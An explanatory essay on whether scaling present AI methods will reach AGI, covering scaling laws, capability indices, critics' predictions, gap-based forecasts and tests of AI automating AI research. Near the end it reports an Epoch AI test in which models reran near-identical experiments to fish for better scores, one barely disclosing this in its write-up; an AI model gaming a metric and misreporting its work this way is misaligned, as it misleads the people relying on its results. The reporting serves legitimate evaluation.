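In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. They hope to reach it in five to ten years. In 2025 Silver and Sutton had written that existing technology was a strong enough foundation for the era of experience. Sutton now calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants fundamentally new ideas.

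The lab's first research post returns to the first step of the Alberta Plan. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI* explains that ordinary gradient descent adjusts all the weights in response to each error, so it also learns noise. NetworkIDBD, a version of IDBD for neural networks, learns which signals deserve credit. In the lab's tests, it found the real pattern where ordinary gradient descent did not.

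BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the algorithms at Sutton's Oak Lab learn without storing or replaying data, which saves memory and energy. But this can waste experience, because an agent can learn only once from a rare event that it could otherwise have replayed a hundred times. Unless each update is far better than today's, Oak Lab's agents will use less power but need more experience, which is scarcer than power in the real world.

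The power target is extremely ambitious. If the agent used all trillion weights ten times a second, 20 watts would allow 2 trillionths of a joule per use. Just reading a weight from ordinary computer memory takes many times that, so the agent would have to use only a small share of its weights at any moment or run on a different kind of hardware.

Sutton also says that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The main published experiments with that method showed it curing loss of plasticity, a different problem. Giving each weight its own step size might help with forgetting, since it can keep important weights from changing, but a convincing test would need a large network that learns many unrelated skills and keeps them.

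Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to such a test. Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Fortune, 2026). The great successes of reinforcement learning from scratch, in Go, chess and video games, all relied on a simulator and a clear score. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that those agents never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world, and neither company has yet shown an agent that does.

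## Whether extending present methods is enough

Sutton wants new learning algorithms, and Yann LeCun wants to stop relying on language models. The leading companies have mostly kept extending their existing methods with more computation, data and reinforcement learning. If that is enough, ordinary development will close the remaining gaps.

DeepMind researchers made a bold case for scaling in 2022, when they introduced Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images and control a robot arm. They wrote that increasing data, computation and weights could produce an agent capable of many tasks and quick to adapt to more. *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026), a position paper that recommends systems of cooperating agents, argues that the returns from scaling diminish. The returns do diminish, but it is less clear what that means for ability.

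### What the scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Researchers find one by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

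Here L is the average loss per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect model. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so using ten times as many weights and ten times as much data requires 100 times as much computation.

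| Weights | Training tokens | Relative computation | Loss | Distance from the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 100 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 10,000 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each 100-fold increase in computation halves the gap between the loss and its floor. The last increase in the table takes 10,000 times as much computation as the first and lowers the loss by a quarter as much. It would also use nearly half of the world's public text, going by Epoch AI's estimate of the total. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers reanalysed the DeepMind data and got a higher floor, about 1.82, but the returns still diminished similarly.

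A small fall in loss can still matter a great deal, because loss is averaged over all tokens, and most are easy to predict. Suppose one token in 100 decides whether an argument is right, and a better model raises the probability of that token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.022. The last step in the table lowers the average loss by nearly three times that amount.

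The formula doesn't show which tokens a model will predict better, so it can't show which abilities a lower loss will bring. It also covers only pretraining. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it reported that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the computation used for reinforcement learning and for each answer. Developers could therefore improve a model by increasing either one, but each further gain of the same size still required multiplying the computation.

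### Progress on a common scale

Measured ability has risen steadily all the same. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by assuming that a model's score on each one follows a curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

In this formula, *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models take overlapping sets of tests, Epoch AI can place the models of 2023 and 2026 on one scale even though no single test suits both.

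Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to its November 11 newsletter, Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier pace, a five-point gain would have taken about four months, but this one took about two.

In the same week, Stanford's AI100 study concluded that scaling is hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. Both findings could be right. The index measures what models can do, regardless of what made them better, and since 2024 developers have added reasoning training and better harnesses as well as more computation. The rise in the index is therefore strong evidence that the present line of research has not stalled, but weak evidence that size alone is responsible. The index also covers only abilities that have benchmarks, and its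 top two models still fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's own tests of office work.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton, now a critic of language models, wrote the essay that their defenders cite most. "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) describes a pattern that recurred several times in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation did better in the long run. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

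Some recent results fit the pattern. The brain-inspired hierarchy in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model turned out to be unnecessary. General models achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad without the geometry engine that DeepMind built for AlphaGeometry.

However, the essay compares general methods with hand-built knowledge, not old general methods with new ones. The transformer was a new architecture, and it fits the essay's lesson because it replaced earlier networks largely by making better use of computation. Sutton himself doubts that language models fit this lesson. He told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they use enormous amounts of computation but are also a way of putting in human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. The essay is a good reason to be wary of elaborate designs like LeCun's six modules, but not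 a reason to prefer predicting text to another method that also improves with computation.

### Barriers that fell and barriers that stand

Defenders of scaling also point to things that language models have done after critics said they never would. LeCun gave a famous example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. By early 2023, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly.

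Gary Marcus's record is more mixed. In May 2022 he listed five things he expected no AI to be able to do in 2029. One was turning arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Models have now produced computer-checked proofs of major new results, so this prediction has nearly failed, if it hasn't already. Another was working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. That prediction looks safe for now, since even the best general model is still unreliable at controlling a simulated humanoid.

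François Chollet was partly right in predicting that larger language models would not solve his ARC grid puzzles and that the field needed new ideas. He made this argument in June 2024, when he helped launch a prize of more than $1 million for solving the puzzles. Six months later OpenAI's o3, a language model that had been through a new kind of training, scored 87.5% on the original puzzles at its most expensive setting. Chollet called this a breakthrough, but said that nobody could have got the same result by giving GPT-4 more computation.

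A fourth prediction is that AI will keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029 because of rare and unusual errors, according to a summary of *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025). Nothing has refuted this so far.

Optimists have also predicted poorly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, radiologists still read scans, often with AI's help.

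Predictions that language models will never do a task have a poor record when the task consists of text and has a clear answer. That record is less informative about the remaining gaps, because critics tend to name things that models can nearly do, and developers then work on those things. The limits people remember are therefore the ones most likely to be overcome. The predictions that have held up involve physical work or long-run reliability, and progress on proofs is weak evidence of progress on either.

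### Errors that multiply

LeCun's best-known technical argument is that long answers are bound to go wrong. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and the model can never get back, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is:

P = (1 − e)^n

Alaswad and colleagues give a version of this argument in their case for world models. Even a low error rate per step makes a long task unlikely to be completed without a mistake. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. For 10,000 steps, it is about one in 22,000.

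The weak point is the assumption that a model can never get back. Suppose it notices and corrects a share c of its errors. The formula becomes:

P = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

If c is 99%, meaning that 99% of errors are caught, the rate of uncaught errors falls from one in 1,000 steps to one in 100,000, and the chance of finishing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 37% to 99%. The chance is 90% for 10,000 steps and 37% for 100,000, so a model can work 100 times as long with the same risk of failure.

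Reasoning models can correct their own mistakes. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to check its work and try alternatives without being shown how. An agent that writes a program can also run it and read any error messages. The long proofs of 2026 would be nearly impossible if models couldn't correct mistakes along the way.

LeCun's argument would be better without the assumption that errors are independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the 2025 paper on long tasks, found that a model is more likely to make a mistake when its context window already contains its own mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models, which also extend present methods, did not.

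World models have the same problem, since a planner's predictions drift further from reality with each imagined step. Alaswad and colleagues argue that a world model can correct itself by comparing its predictions with what it observes. That is true, but a language model that runs a test and reads the result does much the same.

The argument still applies where errors are hard to detect. A mistake in a business plan, for example, may go unnoticed for months. If an agent caught only half its errors, its chance of completing 1,000 correct steps would be 61%, and its chance of completing 10,000 would be under 1%. How far an agent can get therefore depends more on whether it can detect its own errors than on whether it predicts tokens.

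### Training in skills one at a time

Some critics accept that models will keep improving but think they are improving in the wrong way. Patel objects that developers are using practice environments for web browsers and Excel to add skills one by one, when a general learner would pick up such skills by itself.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the argument most clearly in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, and that developers choose much of the models' reinforcement learning with benchmarks in mind. This would explain why models do so well on tests but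 make strange mistakes in practical use.

One reply is that adding skills one by one might produce a system that can do a large share of existing work. The US government's O*NET database describes the work of about 900 occupations in roughly 19,000 tasks. If a practice environment cost $100,000 per task, covering them all would cost $1.9 billion, which the largest companies could afford. However, the system would lack knowledge of how a particular firm does things, and it would need new training whenever a job changed.

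The other reply is that training on enough different skills eventually produces a general learner. The best precedent is pretraining, which gave language models the ability to learn from examples in their context window even though nobody trained them specifically to do so. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is also evidence against comparing such models to a student who has only memorised techniques. But those games are short and have definite goals, and companies don't disclose which games and puzzles they trained their models on. A convincing test would keep a whole profession out of the training data and measure how much practice a model needed to become good at it.

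### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they are concerned that forecasts of AI automating its own research rest mostly on tests where success is easy to check.

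Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), in which agents received two research questions from other researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers, but the original researchers rejected both.

The team had surveyed twelve coauthors beforehand. Seven put the chance of meeting the highest standard at 30% or less, four put it at 40–60%, and one at 95%. Seven expected creativity and judgement to be the cause if the agents fell short, and only one expected execution to be. The agents could run the experiments but did not produce research that experts would accept, which fits the majority's guess but doesn't establish the cause.

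Two case studies can't show that the gap is growing. That would require giving the same open-ended tasks to successive models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. An accept-or-reject verdict can also hide progress. If acceptance requires a quality of 70 out of 100, a model that improves from 30 to 60 is rejected both times, while its score on a mathematics test might rise from 30% to 60%.

Even so, this objection is more serious than the one about multiplying errors, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers. Some skills learned on checkable tasks clearly carry over to open-ended ones, since the agents' engineering was good enough to complete the research projects. But nobody has shown that judgement about which questions are worth asking also carries over.

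### Between "enough" and "a dead end"

Few prominent researchers hold either extreme. Khoja and Hiscott, whose article had substantial input from Dan Hendrycks, expect routine work plus one standard breakthrough to be enough. They infer what routine work can do from how quickly scores were rising. On MindCube, a test of memory for spatial layouts, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. They also note that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts, while Anthropic's models gave far fewer. If one company has already reduced a problem that much, its rivals probably don't need a scientific discovery to catch up.

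They think only continual learning will require a breakthrough. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who suggested in August 2025 that developers might train a model to learn better from its context, or even update its weights while it reads. Experiments since then have produced useful partial methods, but no advance comparable to the first reasoning models.

Demis Hassabis estimated that AGI still needed "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs" beyond scaling, according to TeamDay's summary, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. Khoja and Hiscott's scheme classes an advance the size of the transformer as a paradigm shift, so the difference between needing "one breakthrough" and "one or two breakthroughs" is much larger than it sounds. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported in May that Hassabis had since shortened his forecast because he increasingly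 believed the industry had found the right technical path. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he has shortened it again. He may still think AGI needs a breakthrough, if he expects one soon.

Sutskever calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks the field is returning to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers. He doubts that 100 times more scale would transform everything. People generalise far better than models do, and he takes this as a sign that machine learning is missing a principle.

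He also complains that scaling left little room for other ideas. Chollet made a similar complaint in 2024, saying that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026) revived the remark in October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet blamed OpenAI for ending open publication of leading research and for drawing everyone's attention to language models. This objection could be right even if scaling works, since another route might have been faster. It is weaker now that investors have put billions of dollars into the alternatives, partly because language models made AI so valuable.

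At the sceptical end, LeCun argued in July 2026 that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, according to Dina. One of his reasons is that small children learn more by looking around than any chatbot can learn from reading. This is an argument against training on text alone, but the leading models now learn from images and sound too.

| Who | When | What a general system needs |
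|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Gato team | 2022 | More data, computation and weights |
| Khoja and Hiscott | October 2025 | Routine work and one standard breakthrough, in continual learning |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Research into why people generalise better |
| Hassabis | Late 2025 | One or two advances the size of the transformer |
| LeCun | July 2026 | World models as the foundation, not language models |
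| Sutton | July 2026 | Fundamentally new ways of learning from experience |

Many of these people have a stake in the answer. Sutskever, LeCun and Sutton founded laboratories whose value depends on the leading companies having missed something, while Hassabis and Amodei run companies that need investors to believe the opposite.

### What 76% of researchers doubted

A survey should be less open to this problem. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published the most widely quoted one in March 2025 as part of a study of the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 participants, and 76% of those who answered the question thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

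The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because participants chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. Two-thirds of the participants worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, so the survey may have missed many of those who build the largest models, though academics also have less of a financial stake in the answer.

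The study's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its method for training one in January 2025, so participants had little time to see what reasoning training could do. In answer to another question, 61.8% said that at least half of a system would have to consist of symbolic techniques for it to reach human-level reasoning. Evidence against that view came within months, when general language models wrote gold-medal Olympiad proofs in ordinary language.

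The panel's own reasons for doubt have held up better. The Decoder lists them as poor long-term planning, the inability to learn continuously and the lack of a structured memory for past events. All three still appear on lists of gaps from 2026.

The survey's wording also leaves open how much participants thought was missing. Most thought something was, but someone who expected AGI to need one more modest breakthrough could honestly answer that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to succeed. Khoja and Hiscott could have given that answer while expecting AGI within a few years.

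### What counts as an extension

Stuart Russell, a member of the panel, was blunter than the survey. In 2025, TechSpot quoted him as calling the vast investment in scaling misplaced and saying that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steeply since then, which seems to contradict him unless "the conventional sense" means giving a larger model more text. In that case, he could be right about pretraining, and reasoning training could explain the rise.

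Defenders of scaling have been just as flexible. When Gato came out, Nando de Freitas, who co-wrote the Gato paper, said that the game was over and that it was "all about scale now". But his list of scaling challenges included smarter memory and innovative data. If better memory counts as scaling, the claim that scaling is enough is very hard to refute.

The same system could be described as an extension of present methods or as a breakthrough. If a company released a language model that wrote each day's lessons into a small memory layer every night and kept them for years, Amodei could call it an extension, since he described such methods as "very close to the ideas we have now". Khoja and Hiscott would call it the standard breakthrough they were waiting for, and a critic who had always said that frozen weights were the problem would feel vindicated.

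Hardly anyone still defends the narrowest claim, that pretraining on more text will be enough without any other change, and the scaling laws show how much compute it would take to try. On the broadest definition, any neural network trained by gradient descent counts as a present method, so LeCun's world models would be an extension too, because his JEPAs learn that way.

Researchers still disagree about whether a general system will have a pretrained language model at its centre. Hassabis, Amodei, and Khoja and Hiscott mostly expect to add to such models, while LeCun and Sutton expect to start from something else. Experiments can help settle this. It would strongly support LeCun's view if a world model trained without human text learned a wide range of unfamiliar tasks faster than a language model given the same computation. So far, systems built on his approach have mostly been used to move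 cups, boxes and simulated blocks.

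## Turning a list of gaps into a forecast

Forecasters can get from a list of missing abilities to a date in four steps:

1. They list what a system still needs in order to meet a stated definition of AGI.
2. They judge how large an advance each item needs.
3. They estimate how likely each advance is by a given year.
4. They combine the estimates into one probability.

The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* recommends forecasting each ability separately like this, and suggests that most people who tried it would probably expect AGI later.

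### Combining the estimates

Suppose AGI needs three more advances, in continual learning, world models and judgement on open-ended work, and each has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If they are independent, the chance of getting all three is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

So a forecaster can think every advance likely and AGI unlikely. But if the same discovery would produce all three, they arrive together or not at all, and the chance is 70%. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Say there is an even chance that AI research goes quickly, making each advance 90% likely, or slowly, making each 50% likely. Each is still 70% likely overall, but the chance of all three is now 43%. (It could also be below 34%, if success in one area drew researchers away from the others, but never below 10%.)

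The same applies to dates. If three independent gaps each have an even chance of closing within three years, the chance that all three do is 12.5%. If each gap's yearly chance of closing stays constant, it would take nearly seven years to reach an even chance of closing all three.

A list of gaps leaves out any that nobody has noticed. *Underdetermination at the frontier* points out that when observers have not seen a bottleneck, it is hard to tell whether none exists or progress has not reached it yet. A forecaster can still allow for an unnoticed gap by multiplying the whole forecast by the chance that it won't prevent success. If there is a 50% chance that a fourth gap exists, and a 70% chance of closing it in time if it does, the multiplier is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.85.

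Some gaps may not need closing. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs on Epoch AI's board-game test. If notes and a long context window are good enough for most jobs, AGI may not need a new way to update weights. Results from one board game are weak evidence for this, but they are a reason to give it some probability.

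| Assumption | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Three independent advances | 34% |
| Three advances that all depend partly on the pace of research | 43% |
| Three advances that arrive together | 70% |
| Three independent advances and a definite fourth | 24% |
| Three independent advances and a possible fourth | 29% |
| Three independent advances, one with a 50% chance of a workaround | 42% |
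| The possible fourth gap and the possible workaround | 35% |

The last two adjustments nearly cancel out, so making only one of them biases the forecast. The length of the list matters too. Ten independent requirements at 90% each also give 35%, and anyone can make AGI look unlikely by splitting the problem into enough pieces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

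### Three forecasts and their definitions

In October 2025, after going through a list of this kind, Adam Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% on the ten-ability definition of AGI by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott don't give a probability for each gap, so these figures are Khoja's overall judgement rather than a calculation from separate estimates.

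They expect routine work to close every gap except continual learning, so the forecast depends mostly on that one. If the routine gaps together had a 90% chance of closing by the end of 2028, continual learning would need a 56% chance to make the overall chance about 50%. A weak workaround for continual learning would not be enough, because a model scoring above 95% can lose fewer than five points in total and must therefore earn more than half the points for memory storage.

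Khoja and Hiscott were replying to Andrej Karpathy, who had just said that AGI was about a decade away. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, dates the interview to 17 October and quotes his answer when asked what the bottleneck was: "Actually making it work." Karpathy used "AGI" to mean a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and remarked that people now tend to leave out physical work. His definition is more demanding than Khoja's, which explains some of the difference between 2028 and 2035.

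The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has mostly extrapolated trends instead of listing gaps. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest method assumes that the speed-up programmers get from AI, minus one, grows exponentially:

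months = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present speed-up, U is the speed-up at the milestone, and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. With those values, reaching the milestone takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. If the present speed-up were 1.2, the milestone would come a year later.

The group got similar dates from two other trends, in the length of coding tasks and in company revenue, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But all three methods feed into the same model, and the forecasters admit they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their views. Brendan Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to account for "unknown unknowns". This discount is about the same size as the one for the possible fourth gap above.

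Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecast sharply on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point where a company would choose a staff of only AI researchers over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that they also give a 35–65% chance of "AGI" by the end of 2027, meaning AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

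Other forecasts cover an even wider range. Hassabis said in January 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away. Khoja and Hiscott quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as predicting AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true on time. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers.

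| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers | 2023 | 50% by 2047 | AI that does every job better and more cheaply than people |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | 2028 to 2030 | Consistent ability across all cognitive tasks, including inventing hypotheses |
| Clark | September 2025 | End of 2026 or 2027 | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many disciplines |
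| Karpathy | October 2025 | About 2035 | AI that does any economically valuable task |
| Khoja | October 2025 | 50% by end of 2028, 80% by end of 2030 | A score above 95% on the ten abilities of a well-educated adult |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 35–65% by end of 2027 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The AI Futures Project uses a much stricter definition than Khoja but forecasts an earlier date, so definitions can't explain their disagreement. The project made its forecast a year after Khoja, and it expects AI to do most of the remaining research.

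Its record is mixed. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. By November they thought the boost AI gives to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast that changes this much within a year should have wide margins of error.

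### Can AI find the missing methods?

If AI systems could do the research themselves, several gaps might close quickly and at about the same time. This possibility is the best argument for treating the three advances as linked, and it could also raise the 70% probability given to each.

AI already does most of the coding at the leading companies. Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, May 2026) that the vast majority of people he met at leading laboratories and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic says that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its work, but that Claude handles the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. That description would not cover a missing ability that needs a paradigm shift.

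METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration. The estimate surprised many forecasters. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the case.

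Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Some progress comes from using more computation for training, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation for experiments does not speed up, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on about ten times because the easy ideas run out, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

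Karthik Tadepalli argues that extra computation for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. In Cotra's model, making software improve 2.5 times as fast would take 6.25 times as much labour if labour alone drove the change, but only about three times as much if computation for experiments had also doubled relative to its old trend. Tadepalli also objects that faster AI research does not imply AI that can match experts in every field, because other fields may need data that nobody can collect quickly.

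Faster coding alone can't produce a tenfold gain in output. Commenting on a forum post by Thomas Kwa of METR about Anthropic's code output, a reader noted that if half of the work is not coding and is a strict bottleneck, output can at most double, however fast the coding gets. By the same logic, a tenfold gain would leave no more than a tenth of the original work at its old speed, so AI would have to help with nearly everything, including deciding what to try.

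### Two tests of whole research projects

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test, published in October, that covers this whole process. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They had to invent a method for training a language model after pretraining that would beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

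Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied earlier techniques. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up.

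GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while the test was under way, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra got the best score of the models by partly rebuilding the paper's method, but did not match the paper's result. Fable 5 didn't match it either, even when the researchers gave it the full text. The models therefore had trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out.

The test covers only one invention, and it compares the models with a human success. Most human teams with the same budget would probably not have produced a method worth choosing for such a test, so 15% could be better than a typical team would manage. Owen and Bye did not run human teams under the same conditions. The test also does not measure how much faster a human researcher works with these models, which the METR estimate depends on.

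In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions with no score to maximise. One was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when data has changed. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The papers they wrote were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

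The logs are more informative than the scores. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents tended to drop ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of changing the design. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness produced nearly all the same failures.

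Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not inflate their results, and they dropped attractive claims that failed to hold up. This may be because they had no metric to improve. The study also has weaknesses. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Two projects are also too few to give a success rate.

METR found a similar weakness in November when it gave newer models tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents do much better when a program scores their work. In a Prime Intellect project, agents looked for ways to train a small language model to a fixed loss in fewer steps, and they beat the human baseline.

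These failures don't rule out a large speed-up at Anthropic. A researcher who chooses a good question and spots a dead end in ten minutes can leave days of engineering to agents. A laboratory working this way would close gaps faster, but people would still have to recognise the right idea. Doubling the pace of all the remaining work would cut the nine years left of Karpathy's decade to four and a half, while doubling the pace of only half the work would cut them to just under seven.

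### From first paper to leading model

The missing methods may already be in published papers. If so, the forecast depends largely on how long an idea takes to get from a paper into a leading model, and that time has varied greatly in the past.

Muon, an optimiser, came out of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* dates it to October 2024 and credits it with cutting the contest's training time by 21%. Nine months later, in July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights trained using a version of Muon. Looping a transformer's layers took about eight years to get from the Universal Transformer of 2018 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Chain-of-thought reasoning took 32 months to get from the first paper on prompting it, in January 2022, to OpenAI's first reasoning model.

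Sparse memory updates, one of the more promising methods for continual learning, date from October 2025. If adoption took as long as it did for Muon, a leading developer would have started using them in July 2026, but none is known to use them. Adoption would come in June 2028, close to Khoja's median, if it took as long as it did for reasoning models, and in 2033 if it took as long as it did for looping.

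Muon is probably the worst guide of the three. It replaced a single component, and a test that needed little compute showed within hours that it worked. But a method for learning over months needs tests that last for months, and developers would have to repeat their safety tests as the weights changed.

All three examples are also successes, so their average is too optimistic. According to the forum post on Hassabis's list, papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning go back to the early 1990s, but Hassabis still named hierarchical planning as a missing ability in 2025.

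AI might shorten these delays more than it speeds up invention, since turning a paper into a working system is largely engineering. But in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 had the paper, the computing time and an automatic score, and still could not reproduce the gain.
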